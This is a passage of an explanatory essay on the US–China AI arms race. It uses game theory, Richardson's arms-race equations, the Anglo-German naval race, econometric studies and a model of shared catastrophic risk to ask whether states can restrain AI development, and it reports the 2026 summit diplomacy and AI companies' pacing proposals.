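# Arms races in AI and whether states can hold back

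## What an arms race is and where the AI race stands

An arms race is a competition in which each state builds up its capabilities in response to a rival's. Britain and Germany raced in battleships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union raced in nuclear weapons for most of the Cold War. Officials, executives and researchers now use the term for artificial intelligence, mostly with the United States and China in mind. In this race, the two countries build up AI models and compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run the models.

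The question underlying most of the debate is whether a government that already had all the AI it needed to rule its own people would stop developing AI while its rivals carried on. Such a government's software could spot conspiracies early, its generals couldn't plot without leaving traces, and no crowd could bring it down.

A ruler who wanted AI only to stay in office might. But control at home does nothing about foreign powers, and a regime with no domestic enemies left can still lose a war. So the answer depends on how much harm a rival with better AI could do, and on whether the rivals might agree to restraint together. (Restraint covers any deliberate limit on AI development, from going more slowly, which the companies call "pacing", to a pause, meaning a full stop for a time.)

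### The security dilemma

A person who fears a neighbour can call the police, but a state that fears another state has no similar authority to turn to. The United Nations has no army of its own, and the United States and China can each veto any Security Council action against themselves. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, by which they mean the absence of any authority above states, not chaos. A promise between two great powers therefore lasts only as long as both want to keep it, and each has to consider that the other may stop wanting to.

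The political scientist John Herz described the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). A state that can rely on nobody else gathers power to protect itself. Its neighbours can see the power but not the motive, so they feel less safe and arm as well. The first state now faces better-armed neighbours, so it arms again. This spiral can happen even when every state wants only to be left alone.

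In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis identified two conditions under which the spiral is worst. The first is that attack has the advantage over defence, which makes even a small lead dangerous and waiting risky. The second is that weapons for attack look the same as weapons for defence. Fixed fortifications are clearly defensive, for example, but tanks could be meant for either.

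Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in software helps defenders patch them and attackers exploit them, and nobody can tell from the model which use its owner intends. It is much less clear whether AI favours attack overall.

States arm out of ambition as well as fear. Some want more territory or the power to dictate terms to others. Ambitious and frightened states look much alike from outside, since both arm and both say they are defending themselves. They would act differently if each knew for certain that its rival had stopped. The frightened state would gladly stop too, while the ambitious state would continue because it has the most to gain from racing when its rival has stopped. Real governments have both motives, and even a government that acts purely from fear has no good way to prove it.

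### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can express this difference in numbers. Suppose two states, A and B, each decide once whether to restrain their AI development or to race, without knowing the other's decision. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B. Higher numbers are better.

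The prisoner's dilemma fits two states that would each most like to race alone:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains itself, A gets 3 from restraint and 4 from racing, so A races. If B races, A gets 1 from restraint and 2 from racing, so A still races. The same reasoning applies to B, so both race and get 2, although both could have had 3. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no side gains by changing its own choice alone. The only equilibrium in this game is for both sides to race. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium because either side could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by racing.

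The trust dilemma, better known as the stag hunt, changes one thing. Here each state likes mutual restraint best, and racing alone comes second:

| Trust dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now does better to match B, restraining if B restrains (4 against 3) and racing if B races (2 against 1). That gives two equilibria, one in which both restrain and one in which both race. A state might have such preferences if it thought racing could produce AI that nobody controls, which even the winner would regret.

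In the trust dilemma, A's choice depends on the probability *p* it assigns to B restraining. On average, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. A therefore does better by restraining when *p* is above one half.

That threshold depends heavily on how bad it is to be the only one to hold back. For a state that expects a rival's lead to be ruinous, the 1 in the table might become −7. Restraint is then worth 11*p* − 7, which beats racing only when *p* is above 0.9. Two governments could both prefer a joint halt, each see an 80 percent chance that the other is acting in good faith, and still race.

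In the prisoner's dilemma, the same sum gives 1 + 2*p* for restraint and 2 + 2*p* for racing. Racing is better by one point whatever *p* is, so only a change in the payoffs, not reassurance, could make restraint the better choice. If a state that raced alone could expect a penalty of more than one point, from sanctions or sabotage, for example, its payoff would fall from 4 to below the 3 it would get from mutual restraint, and the game would become a trust dilemma.

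Much of the disagreement about AI restraint is about which table is right and how bad its worst outcome is. Both tables are crude, with only two players, one decision and no accidents. Formal models of racing relax those assumptions.

### How AI differs from a weapon

Companies build the leading AI models and sell access to them, whereas governments ran the projects that built the atomic bomb. A government that wants restraint therefore has to impose it on firms with customers and investors, and one that wants to keep a lead has to protect technology that is partly on sale. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) argues that adversaries don't need to break into American military systems, because those systems are built on publicly released models. Distillation means training a model on another model's answers, so a rival can copy a model's abilities by asking it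 questions, which isn't possible with a nuclear weapon.

AI is also useful in peacetime. A country that scraps a missile loses no income, but one that holds back its AI gives up some growth, medical research and better software every year that the limit lasts, whether or not a rival ever threatens it. The overlap between military and civilian uses also makes an agreement hard to write, since hospitals may want to buy the same model that a ministry wants to ban. It makes cheating harder to detect too, because a forbidden training run can look from outside like any other work in a data centre.

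AI may speed up its own development, and this is the difference that worries people most. An invented example shows why it matters in a race. Suppose the leader, the state ahead in capability, is six months in front of the follower, and each gains one unit of capability a month. The gap stays at six units. Now suppose that any model at level 30 doubles its owner's speed of research. The leader reaches 30 when the follower is at 24. Over the next six months, the leader climbs to 42 and the follower to only 30. The follower is still six months behind, but the gap in capability has doubled to 12 units.

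If the leader had instead paused at 30 for those six months, the follower would have caught up. Acceleration therefore makes a pause more damaging for the leader and makes the follower more afraid of being left behind. At the extreme, the fear is that one state will gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others and keep that position. In these arguments, a state usually gains that advantage through superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

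Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, recently said that self-improving AI will require international cooperation, according to the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

### Who leads, and what each government wants

As of December 2026, the United States leads the AI race. The strongest models on the market come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China has the best open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, but these are some months behind the strongest American models. China looks further behind in chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

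Bessent is hardly neutral, but people in the Chinese industry also describe themselves as followers. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the kind of risk that American firms were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace". The newsletter writer Jackie Singh (2026) objects in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* that nobody outside the laboratories can measure who is winning, so the figures come from people who profit from them. This objection is fair for unreleased models but weaker for released ones, which outsiders can test.

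The US government is open about wanting to stay ahead in AI. "Whoever wins with AI wins," President Donald Trump told reporters in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). In a January 2026 memorandum quoted by Singh, the Pentagon uses the phrase "in the AI arms race" in passing while discussing how to design systems so that the military can keep its superiority. As Singh points out, the Pentagon assumes there is a race without arguing for it there.

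Beijing's position is harder to read. President Xi Jinping has said repeatedly that AI must stay under human control. But his government has also dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and, according to Thorbecke (2026) in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, regards calls to slow AI development as an attempt to hold China back. In a September essay about his fears of AI, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, worried most that deepfakes and influence operations could destroy social stability, with cyber threats second, by Thorbecke's summary. He didn't mention human extinction.

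A security minister who accepts that ordering sees AI as both a tool of the regime and a danger to it, and so has a reason to limit AI at home even without an agreement with Washington. Thorbecke expects the same instinct to work against runaway systems, because a party obsessed with control has little incentive to let autonomous machines threaten its grip on power.

China shows signs of taking AI safety more seriously. A policy framework that Beijing released in September lists loss of control among the risks, and officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI. Chinese companies have also started to publish more about safety, though from a very low base. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026 that found developers had published a safety report for only 3.6 percent. Since then, Tencent has issued an 81-page document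 on its Hy4 model with outside evaluations of the most serious risks, and Alibaba has kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed. These steps are about making AI safer to build and do not commit China to building less of it.

The dispute over chips illustrates the security dilemma, since each government can describe its own actions as defensive, yet each step gives the other a reason for the next. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The United States therefore limits which chips China may buy. The most advanced chip it licenses for sale there is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Beijing objects that the controls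 constrain its companies, and it is also responding to them. Bessent said that China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own line of chips.

### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November, and AI came up every time. At the Beijing summit in May, the two delegations discussed guardrails for the most powerful models and a protocol to keep them from criminals and terrorists. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Bessent called it "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead, and said the lead was why Beijing wanted to talk at all. He may be right, since a leader gives up more than a follower by accepting limits. The two sides agreed at the summit to open a new round of talks on AI safety. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security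 interests*, former US officials thought such talks would be useful even if they settled nothing, because they would give Washington some insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

The September summit in Washington went a little further. Trump and Xi jointly addressed, for the first time, the warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Trump had posted beforehand that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which reporters took as a refusal of new limits, while Xi said that AI must remain "always under human control".

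The US and China agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting due by November, and on a communication channel for AI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI of every kind, not specifically AI beyond human ability.) The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Beijing seemed content with the arrangement. A few days later a spokesperson said that China was willing to continue the exchanges,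 according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

A hotline can stop an accident from turning into a war, but it doesn't slow anybody down. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have praised AI as a means of global competition, which makes bold joint action very difficult.

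The November meeting lasted about an hour, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described hand-holding and a brief hug against a background of fresh friction over chips. What the two men agreed about AI depends on whose account one reads:

| Account | What it reports on AI |
|---|---|
| Trump, to reporters | The two leaders agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed; no details |
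| Bessent, on CNBC the next day | They agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI must not act alone in major military operations |
| China's official account | Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control |

The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has only one sentence on AI, placed between telephone fraud and Taiwan. It presents the sentence as Xi's opinion, not as an agreement, and mentions neither guardrails nor weapons. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the military pledge. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) added that neither side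 had explained how the pledge would work.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included that in its published account of the meeting. The pledge Bessent described is much broader, but so far he is the only source for it. Even if Beijing confirmed it, the pledge would govern only how armies use AI, and both countries could still develop the technology as fast as they like. Thorbecke called it the "lowest imaginable bar for cooperation". Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

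### Calls to slow down from the companies

The most specific proposals for restraint have come from the people building the technology. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk". Sam Altman of OpenAI also scaled back his company's development that month. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," he wrote in a post that ABC News quoted.

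On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He also outlined a law for the leading American developers that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, a rule aimed at AI that speeds up its own development. He opposes a general pause.

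The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One company can accept a delay that short without knowing what anyone else will do, but it couldn't accept a year's delay on those terms.

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). They proposed basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December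 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He offered to collaborate and published his company's own figures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Two American companies with similar aims have not yet agreed on what to measure, and two governments that distrust each other will find it harder to agree.

The White House hasn't taken up Amodei's plan. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established firms shape for their own benefit. Trump told foreign leaders on November 19 that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported that month. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation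 as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

He isn't against every limit. Earlier in November, Reuters reported him saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they didn't leave the United States far behind China. By itself, that condition fits a player in the trust dilemma, who would hold back if the other side did. Bessent's insistence on keeping the lead goes further. A deal that froze the American advantage would suit Washington, but it is also the deal that a Chinese government already suspicious of being held back has most reason to refuse.

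## The view that no state can afford to stop

Structural realists would expect any agreement to hold back on AI to break down, whoever was ahead when the two sides signed it. Structural realism is a school of international relations that explains what states do mainly by their situation, and much less by their leaders or ideologies. It predicts that a democracy and a dictatorship facing the same rivals will arm in much the same way, because there is no authority above them. It also predicts that even a ruler with perfect control at home will keep up with his foreign rivals.

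### Survival and imitation

Kenneth Waltz set out the theory in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He assumed only that states want to survive. Many also want wealth, territory or glory, but a state that doesn't survive can't have any of them. Waltz compared states to firms in a market. Nobody orders a firm to cut its costs, but firms that ignore a cheaper method lose customers to those that adopt it, and in time the surviving firms become similar.

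Waltz's military example was Prussia, which won quick victories over Austria in 1866 and France in 1870. The other continental powers soon copied the Prussian staff system, and so did Japan. Britain and the United States didn't, which Waltz thought was because they were outside the immediate competition. So under his theory, a state can skip an innovation if it is far enough from the states that have it. Distance gives much less protection against AI, which can attack computers anywhere.

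John Mearsheimer went further in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He assumed that great powers operate under anarchy, can hurt each other with their weapons, can't be certain of each other's intentions, want above all to survive, and act rationally. From this he concluded the safest position is to be much stronger than everyone else. Waltz thought a sensible state would stop once it had enough power, since too much would frighten others into joining forces against it. Mearsheimer replied that no state can know how much is enough, especially ten or twenty years ahead.

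This argument depends mainly on uncertainty about intentions. Even if Beijing sincerely offered to stop developing AI, Washington would still have to consider what the next Chinese leader would want, because nobody can promise on behalf of a successor. Realists expect a state that stops alone to risk its independence. In the terms of the trust dilemma, they would therefore want near certainty about a rival's intentions before stopping, and they think no state can have it.

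### The argument applied to AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for applying this reasoning to AI in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to be able to do the work of AI researchers by about 2027, and thought it could then make a decade of progress in a year or less. The resulting superintelligence would design new weapons and new ways to disable old ones. He pointed to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with far better technology destroyed a large Iraqi army and lost few of its own soldiers, and thought a lead of a year or two in superintelligence might be just as decisive. He concluded that if the United States stopped, the race would go on and the Chinese Communist Party would win it.

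Aschenbrenner treated the danger of losing control of AI as another reason to be ahead. He argued that a country with a two-year lead could spend six months making its systems safe, which it couldn't do if a rival were two months behind. He therefore wanted the United States to protect its laboratories from spies, build its data centres at home and bring the final stage of development under government direction. It would wait until it was in a position of strength before offering China a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits.

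American officials have since made the case more briefly. In May 2025 Ross Douthat of The New York Times asked Vice-President JD Vance whether the United States could pause if AI became dangerous. Vance answered that he didn't know, because China might carry on and leave Americans "enslaved" to its AI. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*.

The same reasoning applies to China. A Chinese official who believed it would conclude that the American lead is intolerable and that China must close the gap whatever the consequences. Realists would accept this. They think that both governments understand their situation correctly and that the result is bad for both, which is why Mearsheimer called it a tragedy.

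But the conclusion follows only if states' copying of each other has no natural end and falling behind is ruinous. Whether a lead in AI would be so decisive is a separate question, but economists and historians have studied the copying for a century.

### Richardson's model of matching

Lewis Fry Richardson was a Quaker physicist who began writing equations for the causes of war while he served in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His model of an arms race is still the standard one, according to Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*. Let x be country A's level of arms and y country B's. Then

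dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of each equation is how fast a country's arms are growing. The numbers k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. Richardson called a and b "fatigue", which is how much the expense of a country's existing arms slows further building. He called g and h "grievance", which makes a country arm even if its rival has no arms.

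Set fatigue and grievance to 1 for both countries, and suppose first that each reacts mildly, with k and l at 0.5. Arms stop growing when x = 0.5y + 1 and y = 0.5x + 1, which gives 2 for each side. Now raise k and l to 1.2. The same sum gives −5, and as no country can have negative arms, there is no level at which the race stops. If both countries start from zero and we count time in years, their arms grow like this:

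| Year | Each side's arms, k = l = 0.5 | Each side's arms, k = l = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 32 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 268 |

The two races look much the same after one year, but their later course depends on whether ab is greater than kl. If A adds one unit of arms, B eventually adds l/b units in reply, and A then adds k/a units for each of B's, so a full round multiplies the original increase by kl/ab. With mild reactions the multiplier is 0.25 and the increases die out, but with strong reactions it is 1.44 and each round is bigger than the last.

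Because only the product of the two reaction rates, kl, counts, a state that reacts weakly can steady one that reacts strongly. If A reacts at 1.8 and B at only 0.4, kl is 0.72 and the race still ends, with A at 10 and B at 5. Both levels are well above 2, so a stable race can still be expensive. But it ends without a treaty, even though both countries keep responding to each other. States that copy their rivals' arms therefore need not race forever, and a realist has to show that the reactions are strong enough, or the fatigue weak enough, to keep the race going.

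With AI, fatigue may well be weak, because an AI model, unlike a battleship, earns money and helps to build its successor. If both sides keep the mild reactions of 0.5 but their fatigue falls from 1 to 0.4, ab (0.16) is less than kl (0.25) and the race has no end. Chips, electricity and borrowed money still set limits, so fatigue in AI isn't zero, but nobody has measured it.

The equations may also be wrong for a technology whose progress speeds up further progress. Smith cites a 1999 argument by the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that Richardson's approach breaks down under increasing returns, where each addition is worth more than the last. The state in front then tends to become more dominant, and weaker states look for a different kind of weapon. Such a race can settle at any of several levels of arms, so an agreement might move both rivals from a high level to a low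 one. Richardson himself didn't think the spiral was inevitable, and said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

### The Anglo-German naval race

Germany reconsidered its naval race with Britain in the winter of 1911–12. It had been building battleships for more than a decade under laws passed in 1898 and 1900. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the programme, wanted two large warships for every three British ones. He reasoned that such a fleet would have a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, so Britain would have to accept Germany as an equal world power, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015).

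Britain was slow to react, and its planners worried mostly about France and Russia until well after 1906. That year it launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made every rival's fleet obsolete. The ship had ten 12-inch guns, while earlier battleships usually had four. Germany adopted the new type of ship the same year, and in 1908 it went from building three large ships a year to four. The British public then panicked over rumours that Germany was secretly building even faster, while Germans feared a surprise British attack. From 1909 Britain built warships on a massive scale, openly in response to Germany.

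Germany couldn't pay for a reply on that scale. Brose (2014) explains in *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy* that the British government could tax incomes and wealth, while the German government could tax only consumption until 1913 and borrowed the money for half of its new dreadnoughts. Germany also had a huge army to maintain. In 1913 it spent 78.3 million pounds on its army and 23.8 million on its navy, while Britain spent 48.8 million on its navy. When war began, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in service or under construction, and Germany had 26, four fewer than Tirpitz's ratio required.

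Germany decided to put its army ahead of its battleships just after the Agadir crisis of 1911, when it sent a gunboat to Morocco and gained little. Germans called this decision the *Rüstungswende*, or armaments turning point. According to Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, Berlin made it because the crisis had suggested that the fleet was useless for putting pressure on anybody, and because Russia was recovering fast from its defeat by Japan in 1905. Brose calculates that German shipbuilding budgets fell by 15 percent after 1911.

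British historians have usually taken this as an admission that Germany had lost at sea. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Analyzing Germany's Downfall* (2018) disputes that. The army's General Staff planned Germany's wars and had never given the navy a part in them. The generals saw the fleet as a drain on men and money and had never wanted a naval race, so they had no need to concede it. Many German admirals wouldn't concede it either. Germany cut back its effort at sea, but both countries went on laying down bigger ships until 1914.

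Britain and Germany never agreed to slow their naval race. In 1909 Germany offered to build warships more slowly if Britain first promised to stay neutral in a European war. Britain wanted the slowdown first and refused to promise neutrality, because that would have let Germany defeat France and Russia. The British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin in February 1912 and returned without an agreement. 1914-1918-Online argues that the talks could not have succeeded, because neither side would accept a deal that put it at a disadvantage.

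This is a problem for the view that no state can risk falling behind. Germany fell behind in what many people thought was the decisive weapon of the age, and it responded by spending less on it. But realists can point out that the money went to the army, to meet a nearer threat, so Germany only left one race for another. Falling behind also didn't reassure Tirpitz, who by October 1913 feared that his whole policy had been in vain and that Germany might have to gamble on a war.

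The race on land looks much more like the one realists describe. Russia reorganised its army in 1910 to mobilise faster. Stevenson says the Russian planners wanted to be ready for operations in any direction, but the German and Austro-Hungarian governments noticed only the faster mobilisation. Germany passed army laws in 1912 and 1913, France answered by lengthening military service from two years to three, and Russia approved an even larger programme in July 1914. Military spending by the six European great powers rose by about half between 1908 and 1913.

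War cut that race short, so nobody can know whether it would have levelled off. In an earlier race, between 1887 and 1893, the continental armies competed hard and then settled into a fairly stable balance at a higher level, much as Richardson's equations allow. Stevenson also warns against relying too heavily on the idea of action and reaction, because it describes a spiral without explaining what started it. The spiral in 1910 started with a run of good Russian harvests, which paid for the new army.

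### What the statistical tests found

Richardson tested his model on the combined military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, which he took as support for the model. The evidence is weak, because spending also grows exponentially if each country's generals and arms makers push it up for their own reasons, or if both countries are reacting to a third.

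Later researchers tried to estimate the reaction terms from annual spending figures. If A's budget reliably rises after B's by more than A's income and habits would predict, the reaction term k is above zero. Smith reports that most surveys of this work found only limited evidence of stable equations of Richardson's type. In one of these surveys, *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* (2007), Dunne and Smith concluded that the strength of the reactions is unlikely to stay constant over time, and that studying only two countries leaves out too much of the wider strategic setting.

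India and Pakistan come closest to a textbook arms race. Their military budgets followed a fairly steady pattern of action and reaction from 1962 to 1997, which then broke down around the time both countries went nuclear. Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005), in *Is there an arms race between Greece and Turkey?*, found that the two countries' budgets were linked in the long run, but not in the way Richardson's equations describe. Even for the United States and the Soviet Union, whether the budgets show an arms race depends heavily on how the researcher sets up the test.

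Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2009), in *Determining Military Expenditures*, used data on 136 countries from 1988 to 2003 to test whether a country spends more of its income on its military when its declared or potential enemies spend more. They found an effect so small that it could have been due to chance. In a second test, which left out most members of the two Cold War alliances, they added the spending of all the countries that matter to a state's security, including friendly neighbours, and found that it had a strong effect. One explanation they offer is that governments buy the latest equipment because their neighbours have it, whether or not they feel threatened. Waltz also expected states to imitate each other, but for a different reason.

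Jakobsen found clearer signs of matching in data on 150 countries from 1988 to 2014. Changes in a state's military spending tended to follow changes among its neighbours, and this was true of cuts as well as increases.

None of this proves that governments ignore their rivals. Budgets record what a country spends, which may differ a lot from what its forces can do, and a researcher with enough freedom to choose measures and periods can find almost any result. Most tests also compare quantities of the same thing, such as money or warheads, because those are easy to count. Dunne and Smith think this emphasis on quantity may be misleading, and the AI race is largely about quality. The tests do count against the idea that governments react to rivals in a fixed way, because reactions differ between pairs of countries and change over time. This leaves governments more choice than the strict argument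 implies.

### Tan's model of a race already under way

Richardson's equations account for the strain of spending on arms, but not for the possibility of a global catastrophe. Advocates of racing have to address that possibility, since many of the people building AI think it could end in disaster for everyone. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a shared disaster, however large, wouldn't frighten both sides into stopping. Tan, a finance scholar, published the model in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026.

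It has two players, and each is close to having artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of mental work that people can. Whoever deploys it first is the leader and the other is the follower. The AGI is worth V if it works safely, which happens with probability π. If it isn't safe, the result is a catastrophe that costs each player D. The leader also pays an investment cost I. Finally, S is the share of the prize that goes to the follower. The expected values are

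Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines because if the leader's AGI goes wrong, it ruins the follower too, and the follower gains nothing by having been careful. When a player deciding whether to go first subtracts one line from the other, this term cancels, which Tan calls the cancellation effect. The difference is (1 − 2S)πV − I, so the player goes first whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π).

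The table illustrates this with invented numbers. It compares a catastrophe in which each side loses 200 with one ten times worse. In both cases, the winner takes everything (S = 0), the chance of safety is one half, V is 100 and I is 10.

| | D = 200 | D = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of deploying first | −60 | −960 |
| Value of letting the rival deploy first | −100 | −1,000 |
| Advantage of going first | 40 | 40 |
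| V at which a player rushes to go first | 20 | 20 |
| V at which deployment is worth its risks | 220 | 2,020 |

In both columns the player expects to lose by deploying and deploys anyway, because letting the rival do it is worse by 40. Tan calls the range between the last two rows the "suicide region". With D at 200 it runs from 20 to 220, and with D at 2,000 it runs from 20 to 2,020. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't delay deployment at all. It only increases the number of cases in which deployment is a mistake. (When the winner takes everything, the two thresholds imply that the region exists for any D above zero. The paper states a stricter condition, which doesn't follow from them.)

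A planner who cared about both players would count the catastrophe twice and, in the milder case, wait until V reached 420. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, draws a contrast with an ordinary market, where nobody would build a product with a 50 percent chance of exploding.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. In a standoff between two nuclear powers, a country that doesn't strike survives, so waiting is worth about zero. A first strike then has to be worth more than the full loss expected from it, and the worse the retaliation, the stronger the reason to hold back. With the numbers above, and π now standing for the chance that the strike succeeds, the threshold would be 220 instead of 20. The entire difference comes from assuming that waiting protects a nuclear power but not an AI power.

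The model also assumes that the race is already under way. Its follower is a player whose rival has deployed, so the model assigns no value to the outcome in which neither side deploys. In the example, that outcome would be worth zero to both, which is far better than −60. A state would wait if it were sure its rival would too, and the size of the catastrophe would again affect its decision, because the catastrophe would now be avoidable. Tan acknowledges this difference from models in which states choose before the race begins, which can reach the opposite result. The model therefore shows how two governments behave once each expects the other to deploy, but it doesn't prove that joint restraint is impossible.

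The other large assumption is that the winner takes nearly everything. If the follower could expect 40 percent of the prize, the threshold for rushing would rise from 20 to 100. At 50 percent nobody would want to go first, since the leader would pay the investment cost and get no more than the follower. Tan therefore recommends a treaty to share the gains from AGI, and calculates that in the example the follower's share must be about 48 percent to make the players as patient as the planner.

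Tan also suggests making a developer post a large sum as security, which it would forfeit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The sum would have to be twice what one player would lose in the catastrophe, and Tan admits that nobody could post that much if the catastrophe were global ruin. A smaller sum would still help a little. But both remedies need someone to collect the money or make the winner share, and no such authority exists among states. A realist would say that Tan is right about the problem, but that only a world government could enforce the remedies.

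In the model, the probability of safety, π, rises with the years spent on safety research. If π rose from one half to three quarters, the suicide region in the milder case would shrink from 20–220 to about 13–80. Tan thinks a leader would take that time if it could verify that its rival was years away from AGI, which is close to Aschenbrenner's argument for a large lead. Near the end of the race, however, verification could have the opposite effect, because a follower that saw the leader was about to finish might deploy an unsafe system at once.

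The pressure gets worse if each side thinks it is the careful one. If a government puts its own chance of building safe AGI at 50 percent and its rival's at 40 percent, it will think that going first lowers the risk for everybody. This adds 20 to the advantage of going first if D is 200, and 200 if D is 2,000, so the people most afraid of a catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan sees this reasoning in the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have each justified building powerful AI partly by the danger of leaving it to others.

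Tan expects that a smaller disaster, such as an AI that shuts down hospitals, would not scare governments into cooperating, though many people hope it would. Such a "warning shot" would raise everyone's estimate of D, but D has cancelled out, and where each side trusts itself more than its rival, a higher D speeds up the race. Tan makes an exception for a disaster bad enough to make governments change the payoffs through penalties or a shared prize.

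This is too pessimistic even under the model's own assumptions. A disaster could also teach governments that AI is harder to control than they thought. That would lower π, the chance of safety, which doesn't cancel out. If π fell from 50 percent to 10 percent, the threshold for rushing would rise from 20 to 100, because a prize that the winner probably can't use is worth less. But the shock would have to change both sides' estimates. If only Washington became less confident, Beijing would still see a prize worth rushing for.

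As evidence, Tan points out that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 as researchers' warnings grew louder. This fits Tan's model, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that companies and governments expected large profits and didn't believe the warnings. Anthropic's decision to delay its next AI model also doesn't settle whether Tan is right, because Anthropic had the strongest model on the market, and Tan expects that only a leader that feels safe will slow down.

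## The view that mutual restraint serves each state's interest

Some researchers accept almost all realist assumptions about states and still conclude that the United States and China should both stop short of superintelligence. They argue that a government concerned only with its own survival should prefer a joint halt to a race, as in the trust dilemma, and that its main difficulty is finding out whether its rival will halt too.

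### Turning the case for racing against itself

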